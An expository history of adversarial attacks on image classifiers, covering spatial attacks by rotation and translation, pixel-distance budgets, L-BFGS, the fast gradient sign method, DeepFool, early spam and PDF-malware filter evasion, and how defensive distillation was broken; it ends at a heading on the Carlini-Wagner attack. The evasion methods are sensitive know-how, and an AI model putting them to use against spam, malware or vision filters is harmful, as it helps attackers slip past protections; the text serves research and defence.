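# Spatial adversarial attacks: rotations, translations and deformations in the history of adversarial examples

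## What a spatial attack is and why pixel distance misses it

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still give it the original label. Most of the early research dealt with image classifiers, and for several years it concentrated on pixel attacks, which slightly change the value of each pixel. A spatial attack instead moves the content of the image by rotating it a few degrees, shifting it a few pixels or bending it.

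Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, observes that photographing the same object from a different position is enough to produce a spatial change, whereas the finely tuned noise of a pixel attack is unlikely to occur in the real world. The standard measure of change compares an image with the original pixel by pixel, so a barely visible shift can count as a very large change.

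### Classifiers, losses and attackers

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, scores each label on a fixed list, and returns the label with the highest score. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, whose output depends on a large number of adjustable weights. A loss function measures how bad an answer is with a single number. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Training uses the gradient of this loss, the list of its slopes with respect to the weights, to change the weights step by step in the direction that lowers the loss.

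An attacker turns the procedure round. The weights w stay fixed, and the attacker looks for a change δ to the image x, with correct label y, that makes the loss as high as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the problem as

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(w, x+\delta, y),$$

where S is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The useful slopes are now those with respect to the input: they give, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. An attack that follows them is a first-order attack.

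Computing these slopes requires full access to the model. Many attackers have only query access, so they can submit images and see the answers but can't look inside the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls attacks with full access white-box and attacks with only query access black-box. It considers black-box attacks the most practical, and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. Attacks can also be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the classifier must give a particular wrong label, such as reading a handwritten 9 as a 4.

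Most experiments in this field use three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, such as cats, horses, ships and trucks. Each pixel has three colour values, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains ordinary photographs in a thousand categories, which researchers usually crop and resize to between 200 and 300 pixels a side. Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker picks the worst allowed alteration.

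### Distance between two images

The word "allowed" carries a lot of weight there. Ideally S would contain every altered image to which a person would give the old label, but nobody can write that set down. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, note that a rigorous definition would have to capture human perception formally, and that earlier work settled for a convention: an altered image counts if its distance from the original stays below a small number ε, the budget. The distance comes from the family of lp norms. If r is the list of differences between the two images, one entry per pixel value, then

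$$\|r\|_p = \Big(\sum_j |r_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \|r\|_\infty = \max_j |r_j|.$$

With p = 2, this is the Euclidean length of all the changes. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, however many others change. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, Mądry and colleagues allow an l-infinity change of 0.3 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they allow 8 steps out of 255, or about 0.03.

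Shifting an image by one pixel can change every pixel value. An artificial example is a 28 by 28 image of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternating between black (0) and white (1). If the image moves one pixel to the right and the column that drops off the right edge re-enters on the left, a person sees the same fine stripes as before. But every black pixel is now white and every white pixel black, so all 784 values have changed by 1. The l-infinity distance is 1 and the l2 distance is the square root of 784, or 28, both the largest possible for images of this size.

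Raising the budget enough to allow the shift does not help, because at ε = 1 every possible image is allowed. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can already turn any image into a uniform grey and so defeat any classifier. The grey square lies at an l-infinity distance of 0.5 from the stripes and an l2 distance of 14. By both measures, it is half as far from the original as the shifted stripes are, even though it has no stripes left.

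Stripes are an extreme case, but much the same happens with real digits. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018), a paper on attacks that bend images smoothly, opens with one MNIST digit altered in three ways: shifted by two pixels along one axis and one along the other, rotated by 10 degrees, and gently bent. All three changes look minor, but all three images are far from the original in l-infinity, because l-infinity measures only the largest change to any pixel. Moving a single sharp edge by one pixel is enough to bring the distance close to 1. The paper gives 2/255, a little under 0.008, as a common budget for ImageNet. A one-pixel shift exceeds that even on a soft edge where brightness rises by just 0.01 from each pixel to the next.

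*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports pixel distances for two successful CIFAR-10 attacks from Engstrom and colleagues, in which rotation and translation caused a classifier to label a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. In both attacks, at least 3,010 of the image's 3,072 values differed from the original. The l2 distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the l-infinity distance was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. By comparison, a pixel attack that changes every value by its full limit of 8/255 reaches an l2 distance of only about 1.7.

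Pixel distance can also be small when a change alters what people see. Sharif and colleagues ran online studies with 399 participants and found that altering about 4% of a digit's pixels, an amount comparable to earlier attacks, could reduce people's accuracy to 3%. They had designed those images to mislead people as well as networks, so ordinary pixel attacks of the same size may still be invisible. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives another example, in which removing a few important edges changes what a person sees but adds little pixel distance, and concludes that no single lp norm accounts for human judgements of similarity.

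Barbany Mayor plots both distances for an MNIST digit against the number of pixels by which he shifts it. He argues that an ideal measure would stay nearly flat and close to zero for small shifts, but neither distance does. The practical solution is to measure the movement itself instead of the difference between the two images, so that the budget of a spatial attack is set in degrees of rotation or pixels of displacement.

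### Rotation and translation in three numbers

Engstrom and colleagues describe a combined rotation and shift by an angle θ and two displacements, δu and δv. With the origin at the centre of the image, the content at position (u, v) moves to

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v.$$

The sine and cosine terms rotate the content, and the added displacements shift it. If T(x; δu, δv, θ) is the image after this movement, the attacker's problem becomes

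$$\max_{\delta u,\,\delta v,\,\theta} L\big(w, T(x;\delta u,\delta v,\theta), y\big),$$

with three unknowns where a pixel attack on MNIST has 784. A deformation is less economical. It needs a flow field, which is a displacement vector for every pixel, and a plain shift is the special case in which all these vectors are equal.

The look of the altered image depends on the centre of rotation and on what fills the empty space at the borders. Rotating an image about a corner also shifts its content, so Barbany Mayor keeps the central pixel fixed. The empty space is commonly filled with black, which blends into the black background of MNIST images but leaves dark wedges on a rotated photograph.

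Rotating and shifting an image can also move content to points between pixels. After a rotation by 10 degrees and a shift by (2, −1), the content at (10, 0) lands at roughly (11.85, 0.74), where there is no pixel. Moving every pixel forward to its new place would leave some output pixels without a value, so *Hierarchical Spatial Transformer Network* (2018) works backward from each output pixel, undoing the movement to find the matching point in the original and reading the value there.

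That place usually falls between pixels too, and bilinear interpolation supplies the value. It takes the four surrounding pixels and averages them, giving more weight to the nearer ones. Suppose the place lies a quarter of the way from the left pair to the right pair, and four tenths of the way from the upper pair to the lower:

| Pixel | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0.2 | 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 | 0.09 |
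| Upper right | 0.6 | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Lower left | 0.4 | 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Lower right | 1.0 | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 | 0.10 |

The output pixel gets the sum, 0.40. This averaging loses some detail, so moving an image by a fraction of a pixel also blurs it slightly. The stripes from earlier are the worst case. When they shift by half a pixel, each output value is the mean of a black and a white neighbour, and the result is the uniform grey square.

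### Why interpolation gives the attacker a gradient

Averaging also makes the output change smoothly as the reading point moves. Moving the point in the table a tenth of a pixel to the right raises the output from 0.40 to 0.448. If the program copied the nearest pixel instead, the output would stay at 0.2 until the point passed the halfway mark and then jump to 0.6. The slope would be zero almost everywhere, so a first-order attack could not use it to decide which way to move the point.

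Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, worked out these slopes for a quite different purpose. They wanted to help classifiers, with a module that straightens, crops or rescales an image before the rest of the network processes it. A small network inside the module predicts the transformation, and it had to learn from the class labels alone, so the error at the end of the network had to travel back through the image-moving step. Their bilinear sampler computes output value V from the input values U as

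$$V_i = \sum_{n}\sum_{m} U_{nm}\,\max(0,\,1-|x_i-m|)\,\max(0,\,1-|y_i-n|),$$

where (x_i, y_i) is the reading point for output pixel i, m counts columns and n counts rows. Each max term is zero for pixels a full step or more away, so at most four terms of the sum survive, and they are the four rows of the table.

A small change in the angle θ moves every reading point by a known amount. Each movement changes an output value at the slope just described, and each output value changes the loss at a slope given by the classifier's own gradient. By the chain rule, multiplying these slopes and summing over all pixels gives the slope of the loss with respect to θ, and the same works for δu and δv. The formula has kinks where a reading point crosses from one set of four pixels to the next, and there Jaderberg and colleagues use a sub-gradient in place of the missing slope. Engstrom and colleagues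 adopted this sampler for their attacks. It lets an attacker with full access use gradients to increase the loss by adjusting the three movement parameters, as a pixel attacker does by adjusting pixel values.

### The expectation that networks would tolerate shifts

There were decent reasons to think small shifts would do little harm. The standard image classifier of the period was the convolutional network. Its convolution layers slide small filters, often 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 weights, across the image, and each filter keeps the same weights at every position. When the content moves one pixel to the right, the filter's map of responses should move with it. This property, where the output undergoes the same transformation as the input, is called equivariance.

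Classification needs a stronger property, invariance, where the output stays the same. Pooling layers were supposed to help provide it. A typical pooling layer keeps only the largest response in each 2 by 2 block, so moving a response within its block doesn't change the result. One such layer tolerates only tiny movements, but Jaderberg and colleagues expected the tolerance to build up over a deep stack of convolution and pooling layers, at least for modest movements.

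Data augmentation, which means training on randomly transformed copies of the images, gave another reason to expect networks to tolerate small shifts. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks on random crops and mirror images, and a random crop puts the same object in a slightly different place each time. Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found widespread agreement in the literature that convolutional networks can learn to ignore shifts, although researchers disagreed about what was responsible. Work from 2018 onward explains why a one-pixel shift can still change a network's answer. There was less reason to expect the architecture to handle rotation, since a filter that responds to vertical edges does not turn with the image, so any tolerance had to come mainly from the training data.

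## 2013 to 2014: the first attacks by small pixel changes

### Spam and malware filters

Spammers were fooling classifiers well before anyone tried it on photographs. The most popular spam filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, a method that gives each word a weight according to how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks it if the total passes a threshold. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated the spammer's task as an optimisation problem. Each change to a message has a cost and moves the total by a known amount. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total under the threshold, which the paper calls the "minimum cost camouflage". If that cost is more than the value of getting the message delivered, the spammer should leave the message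 alone.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested a simple attack on two filters trained on Hotmail messages. The attacker only adds words typical of legitimate mail. If the attacker can test messages on the filter, adding 30 words gets half of the blocked spam through. Without feedback, this takes up to 150 words, chosen by comparing public text collections with known spam. Words picked at random from a dictionary made a message look more like spam. Their companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, measured the cost of an attack as a weighted sum of the absolute changes to each feature, which is the lp distance with p = 1 when the weights are equal.

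Both filters were linear, so each word added the same amount to the total whatever else the message contained. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field they worked in, Biggio and Roli recall a growing belief that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. Šrndić and Laskov seemed to confirm this in 2013, when their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear classifier. Biggio and Roli argue that the attack suited linear classifiers but was too simple for nonlinear ones. It did not use the gradient, which shows which features to change for any smooth classifier.

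Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, built an attack on this idea. If g(x) is a score that is positive for malicious inputs, the attacker solves

$$\min_{x'} g(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x) \le d_{\max},$$

where d is a distance suited to the application. The algorithm takes a short step against the gradient of g, pulls the result back to the edge of the allowed region if it has strayed outside, and repeats until the score stops falling.

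They tested it on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, which the classifiers judged by counting about 100 keywords. Removing a keyword can break a file but adding one is easy, so they allowed only additions. Five to ten added keywords were enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. The nonlinear version took somewhat more. Neural networks looked much safer, but mainly because g was nearly flat for most malicious files, so the attack had no slope to follow. Adding a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones gave the attack a direction and raised its success rate. The attack also worked almost as well when the attacker had no access to the classifier and computed the gradients on a substitute trained on 100 files.

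The same work also contains an attack on images, which makes a linear classifier mistake an MNIST 3 for a 7. The attack could change the pixel values by a total of 5,000 grey levels, or 2.5% of the largest total possible. Biggio and colleagues used this distance to represent the attacker's effort and did not claim that the change was invisible. They used the full limit to make the wrong answer as confident as possible, rather than looking for the smallest change that works, because an input that only just crosses the boundary is easy to stop by adjusting the threshold.

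### The smallest change that alters the label

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues were trying to visualise what deep networks had learned when they looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. They expected the object or its background to change noticeably, but the changes were almost imperceptible. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) named the altered images adversarial examples.

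For an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f and a wrong label l, their problem is

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=l, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^m,$$

where m is the number of pixel values. The last condition, the box constraint, keeps the result a valid image. The condition on the label is the awkward one, because an image either has the label l or does not, and a yes-or-no condition has no slope. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss for label l, which falls smoothly as the network comes round to that label:

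$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,|\delta| + L(w, x+\delta, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^m.$$

The number c controls the penalty for changing the image. If c is too high, the solution barely changes the image and the label stays the same, while if it is too low, the label changes but the image is altered more than necessary. The attack therefore solves the problem for a series of values of c to look for the smallest change that still produces the label l. It uses box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients to take better steps than plain gradient descent. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss is not, so the result is an approximation.

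The attack succeeded on every image the researchers tried, against every network. The networks included several small MNIST classifiers, the ImageNet network AlexNet, and a network with about a billion weights that had learned from some 10 million unlabeled YouTube images. The researchers trained a car detector on top of this last network. In their best-known illustration, AlexNet labels a whole column of slightly altered photographs "ostrich".

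"Intriguing properties of neural networks" measured the size of a change to an MNIST image as the root mean square over its 784 pixels. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, an average change of 0.058 reduced accuracy to zero. This is an l2 distance of about 1.6 (0.058 times 28, the square root of 784), compared with 28 for the shifted stripes in the previous section. Random noise is far less harmful. With noise of standard deviation 1, the digits are hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right.

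### Transfer between models

Szegedy and colleagues were most surprised that images altered to fool one network also fooled others. To find out whether this depended on shared training data, they split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 digits and trained one network on the first half. They then altered test digits to fool that network and tested them on two other networks, one with different layer sizes trained on the same half, and one with the same layer sizes trained on the second half. Both of these networks misclassified about 2% of unaltered digits.

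| Test digits | Errors, different layer sizes | Errors, different training digits |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful change (average 0.062) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Same change, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes that fool one network rarely fool another trained on different digits. A minimal change stops right at the decision boundary of the network it was made for, and the other network's boundary often lies slightly further out. Enlarging the changes by more than half, in the same direction, makes the second network misclassify nearly half of the digits, while noise of the same size has almost no effect. An attacker can therefore succeed without full access to the target, as Biggio and colleagues had already found with their substitute classifiers.

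Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" so improbable that they almost never turn up in a test set, but so densely scattered that there is one near virtually every image. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it. They also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could enlarge a difference between two inputs. The bounds range from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and the product of all eight is about 790,000. These bounds allow a tiny change to grow into a large one, but they do not prove that it does. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that the bounds do not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, and said they did not deeply understand how common such examples are.

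### From a linear score to a one-step attack

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, which is hard to explain if they lie in isolated pockets of the input space. If the errors arose by chance because networks learn very irregular functions, two networks trained separately should have them in different places. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed nearly the opposite cause, that networks are too linear.

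Their argument starts from a model that computes a single score, the sum of each input multiplied by its weight, or w·x. Changing the image by δ changes the score by w·δ. Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε, which is an l-infinity budget. The inputs don't compete for the budget, so the best plan is to move each of them by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative:

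$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w\cdot\delta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where n is now the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. The l-infinity distance stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the effect on the score grows with n.

On a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, each input moves the score by only about 0.0003, but all of them together move it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the score is the logarithm of the odds for "horse", this can lower the probability the model gives a horse from 62% to 39%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every input moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.017, some 55 times less. This explains why noise had a weak effect in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, without assuming pockets.

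A neural network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the popular designs come close, because nearly linear functions are easier to train. Many networks use units that are linear over large stretches, and researchers tune the others to stay mostly in the range where they behave that way. Near a given image, the loss is then roughly

$$L(w, x+\delta, y) \approx L(w,x,y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(w,x,y),$$

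where ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the input. This has the same form as the linear score, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the same reasoning gives the best change:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w,x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method computes one gradient, takes the sign of each entry, multiplies by ε and adds the result to the image, clipping any values that leave the valid range. It is faster than the L-BFGS attack, which solves a series of optimisation problems for every image. However, the change need not be the smallest possible because, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, the method searches only along the sign vector.

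The step is exact for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes. One such model, trained to distinguish 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6%, which the attack raised to 99% at ε = 0.25. With all ten digits and the same ε, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images, and a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the attacked images at ε = 0.1.

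Goodfellow and colleagues also mention that "rotating x by a small angle" towards the gradient reliably produces adversarial examples. Here x is the image treated as a vector of 784 pixel values, so the rotation changes those values and the digit stays upright. The phrase is easy to mistake for an early spatial attack.

### Training on attacked images

Szegedy and colleagues had already added their adversarial examples to the training set, mixing a pool of them with the ordinary digits and constantly replacing some with new ones. A small MNIST network trained this way had an error rate below 1.2% on unaltered test digits, compared with 1.6% for the usual penalty on large weights and about 1.3% for dropout, which switches off random units during training. Accuracy improved only when they also attacked the outputs of the inner layers. Each new example needed its own run of L-BFGS, which made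 the method too slow for wider use.

With the one-step attack it became practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of two losses, one for the original image and one for the same image attacked with the current weights. The examples therefore keep up with the network as it changes. The MNIST error rates of their maxout networks were:

| Network and test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
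|---|---|---|
| Original size, unaltered digits | 0.94% | 0.84% |
| Larger network, unaltered digits | 1.14% | 0.78% |
| Digits attacked with ε = 0.25 | 89.4% | 17.9% |

Random noise could not replace adversarial examples in training. Networks trained on digits with noise of the same maximum size as the attack still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of attacked digits, depending on the kind of noise. This fits the linear argument, in which random changes cancel out, so training on them does little to prepare the network for the worst case.

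The drop to 17.9% was measured against the same one-step attack that the network had trained on, and attacks that take many smaller steps, such as PGD, are a harder test. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was also still 81.4%. Both teams were at least as interested in improving accuracy on ordinary digits, where the gains were small, as in resisting attacks. Researchers began using adversarial training purely as a defence later.

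### How the linear explanation held up

The linear account helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If separately trained networks all resemble the same linear classifier, a change that follows its weights should fool them all, often into the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a maxout network and gave them to a plain linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. An RBF network, which is much less linear because it responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of such cases. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit progressively further along the sign vector, the wrong answers formed one long continuous stretch, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets.

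The linear explanation is weaker as a general law about images with many inputs. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the unaltered image's score can also grow with the number of inputs, in which case the attack's effect does not grow relative to that score. They also gave examples of linear classifiers that small changes do not fool. They argued that vulnerability depends on how close the boundary lies to the data, which linearity alone does not determine.

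Biggio and Roli describe an experiment that traces the weakness to the features a network has learned. In the vision system of a humanoid robot, a deep network turned each camera image into a list of features, and a separate classifier used the list to name one of 28 objects. With a large enough pixel change, the features of a detergent bottle became indistinguishable from those of the target object, although the picture still looked nothing like the target. No final classifier, linear or not, can separate two objects whose features are the same. This doesn't refute Goodfellow and colleagues, because the network that computes the features may itself be nearly linear, but why training produces such features still needs to be explained.

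Biggio and Roli also point out that the weakness of linear classifiers was well known in spam filtering before 2010. The remedy there was to spread the weight evenly over many words, so that a spammer had to change more of them. Under an l-infinity budget, the same remedy makes a classifier more fragile, so fragility depends on which distance limits the attacker. The 3,072 weights of 0.01 have a Euclidean length of about 0.55. Replacing them with a single weight of 0.55 would cut the attacker's gain from 0.96 to 0.017, because only one input would matter and it can move by only 8/255.

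### Small pixel distance becomes the definition

Szegedy and colleagues required the change to be small because a tiny change to an image does not normally turn its subject into something else. Goodfellow and colleagues argued from the precision of digital images, which often store each value in 8 bits and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. A sensible classifier should ignore such differences too, so the label should stay the same if no single value changes by more than the precision of the camera or file. The l-infinity distance is the natural way to express this limit because it measures the largest change to any single value.

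Their own MNIST experiments went far beyond that limit, using a budget of 0.25, which is about 64 steps out of 255 and plainly visible. They defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits. By then, researchers were choosing a budget for each dataset rather than tying it to what a camera can record.

Limiting pixel changes to a fixed budget had several advantages. The budget was supposed to guarantee that the original label still applied, so nobody had to check the altered images. The best step for a linear model could be derived in a line of algebra, and an attack could stay within the budget simply by limiting each pixel value separately. Researchers could also compare two attacks, or two defences, at the same ε. Two surveys from 2018, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* and *A Survey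 of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, start their accounts of attacks with the small added change of Szegedy and colleagues.

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimally perturbed. Minimal changes are useful for measuring how sensitive a network is, but a real attacker would make changes as large as the situation allowed, so Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy as the allowed perturbation grows. Their objection concerns the size of the perturbation, which their own curves still measure in l2 distance. Objections to pixel distance itself grew stronger later.

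The reasons given in 2013 and 2014 suggest that images very close to the original keep its label, but they don't cover images further away, so they support only half of a definition. Szegedy and colleagues noted that views of the same object from different angles are relatively far apart in pixel space and still share a label. Other researchers had argued that deep networks could generalise across such distances. Those arguments assumed that networks would also classify images very close to each original correctly, and the new experiments tested that assumption. Goodfellow and colleagues mentioned translations as an ordinary form of data augmentation. They expected shifted images to appear in any test set, whereas adversarial examples were unlikely to occur naturally.

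## 2015 to 2017: DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD

By the end of 2014, an attacker could choose between the L-BFGS attack, which was slow, and the fast gradient sign method, which often changed the image far more than necessary. Researchers judged a classifier's robustness by how well it withstood the attacks they had, so weak attacks could make a fragile network look safe. Three stronger attacks appeared between 2015 and 2017, and one popular defence proved ineffective.

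### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) wanted a quick and accurate way to measure robustness. They defined a classifier's robustness at an image as the l2 length of the smallest change that alters the label it assigns. To compare datasets, they divided this length by the l2 length of the image's pixel values and averaged over the test images.

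Take a classifier with two labels and a score f(x), which is positive for one label and negative for the other. The decision boundary is the set of images where f is zero. If f is linear with gradient ∇f, a change r reaches the boundary when

$$f(x) + \nabla f \cdot r = 0.$$

Only the part of r that points along the gradient affects the score, and any sideways movement adds length for nothing. The shortest r is therefore a multiple of the gradient, r = a∇f. Substituting this gives a = −f(x)/‖∇f‖², and so

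$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x).$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, its score is 5 and the gradient is (3, 4). The squared length of the gradient is 9 + 16 = 25, so r = −(5/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8). Adding r to the image lowers the score by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, to zero. The length of r is 1, which is the score divided by the length of the gradient.

A neural network's score is curved, so the step usually lands near the boundary, not exactly on it. DeepFool then recomputes the score and gradient at the new point and steps again by the same formula, repeating until the label changes. If the score after the first step were 1 instead of 0, and the new gradient were (0, 5), the second step would be (0, −0.2) and the total change (−0.6, −1.0). Because the steps can converge on the boundary without crossing it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change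 by 1.02. The procedure is a form of Newton's method for finding the zeros of a function. In their experiments it typically needed fewer than three steps.

With more than two labels, there is a boundary between the current label and each of its rivals. Let f_k be the score for label k and f_y the score for the label that the classifier gives the original image. For each rival, DeepFool computes the gap between the scores and the gradient of that gap,

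$$g_k = f_k(x) - f_y(x), \qquad v_k = \nabla f_k(x) - \nabla f_y(x),$$

and estimates the distance to the boundary as |g_k|/‖v_k‖. It picks the rival l with the smallest estimate and takes the step

$$r = \frac{|g_l|}{\|v_l\|_2^2}\,v_l.$$

The nearest boundary may not belong to the label with the second-highest score. If a label's score is 2 points below the top score and the gradient of that gap has length 1, its boundary is at a distance of 2. If another label is 3 points below but its gradient has length 3, its boundary is at a distance of only 1, so DeepFool moves toward that one. It chooses again after each step. The method is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not claim that it always finds the smallest change.

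They compared it with the two older attacks on six networks. For the fast gradient sign method, they used the smallest budget that made a network misclassify 90% of the images. The values below are average l2 changes as a share of the image's length:

| Network and dataset | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
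| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | not run |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | not run |

DeepFool's changes were between 3.5 and 25 times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method. A change with a norm about one five-hundredth of the photograph's was enough to alter GoogLeNet's classification. DeepFool was slower, however, taking 1.1 seconds per image on the CIFAR-10 Network in Network, compared with 0.18 seconds for the fast gradient sign method. L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds.

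The comparison somewhat disadvantages the fast gradient sign method, which was designed for the l-infinity distance and had to use one budget for every image, whereas DeepFool stops as soon as each image crosses a boundary. DeepFool also has an l-infinity version, which moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. In the two-pixel example, that amount is 5/(3 + 4), or about 0.71. The gap is narrower when measured in l-infinity, but DeepFool's changes were still about two to three times smaller on the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

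Testing a defence with a crude attack can also give misleading results. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained their networks for five more rounds on attacked images only. Training on DeepFool images made the MNIST networks about 50% more robust and lowered the LeNet's error rate on unaltered digits from 1% to 0.8%. Training on images from the fast gradient sign method raised that error rate to 4.4% and sometimes left a network less robust than before. When the researchers used both attacks to measure robustness over the same training run, the fast gradient sign method overstated the improvement and did not show an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool revealed.

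The DeepFool paper suggests that training on one-step adversarial images reduced robustness because the images were altered too much, so that some digits had actually changed into others. Doubling or tripling the DeepFool changes before training also reduced robustness, which supports this explanation.

### A defence that seemed to work

Also in November 2015, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that their method, defensive distillation, cut the success rate of an attack from 95% to less than 0.5% on one of their networks. The method needed no attacked images and could be applied to almost any classifier by training it a second time.

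The method works on the last step of the network. A classifier first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit and written Z_i for label i. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Defensive distillation adds a temperature T:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)/T}}.$$

A higher temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its probabilities for every training image. A 7 that looks a little like a 1 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1". A second network with the same architecture then trains on these soft labels at the same temperature, but runs at temperature 1 when in use. Soft labels contain more information than a bare "7", and researchers hoped they would stop the network from fitting the training data too closely and leaving blind spots for an attacker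 to find.

Papernot and colleagues attributed the gain to gradients that were smaller by a factor of 10³⁰. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel added in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method. The same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner slightly modified a standard attack and got the label they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

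The tiny gradients were a side effect of the temperature. During training the network divides its logits by 100, so it learns to make them about 100 times larger to reach confident answers. The network in use skips this division, but its logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner measured the average total size of the logits at 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

Suppose an ordinary network's top label leads a rival by 5 logits. The rival's probability is then e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of the top label's. With a lead of 500 logits, the ratio is about 10⁻²¹⁷, far below the smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can store. The computer rounds it to zero, and the gradient with it. A first-order attack then has no gradient to follow, although the boundary between the two labels may be as close as ever. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*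 classes this as gradient masking, where a defence hides the gradient instead of moving the boundary.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

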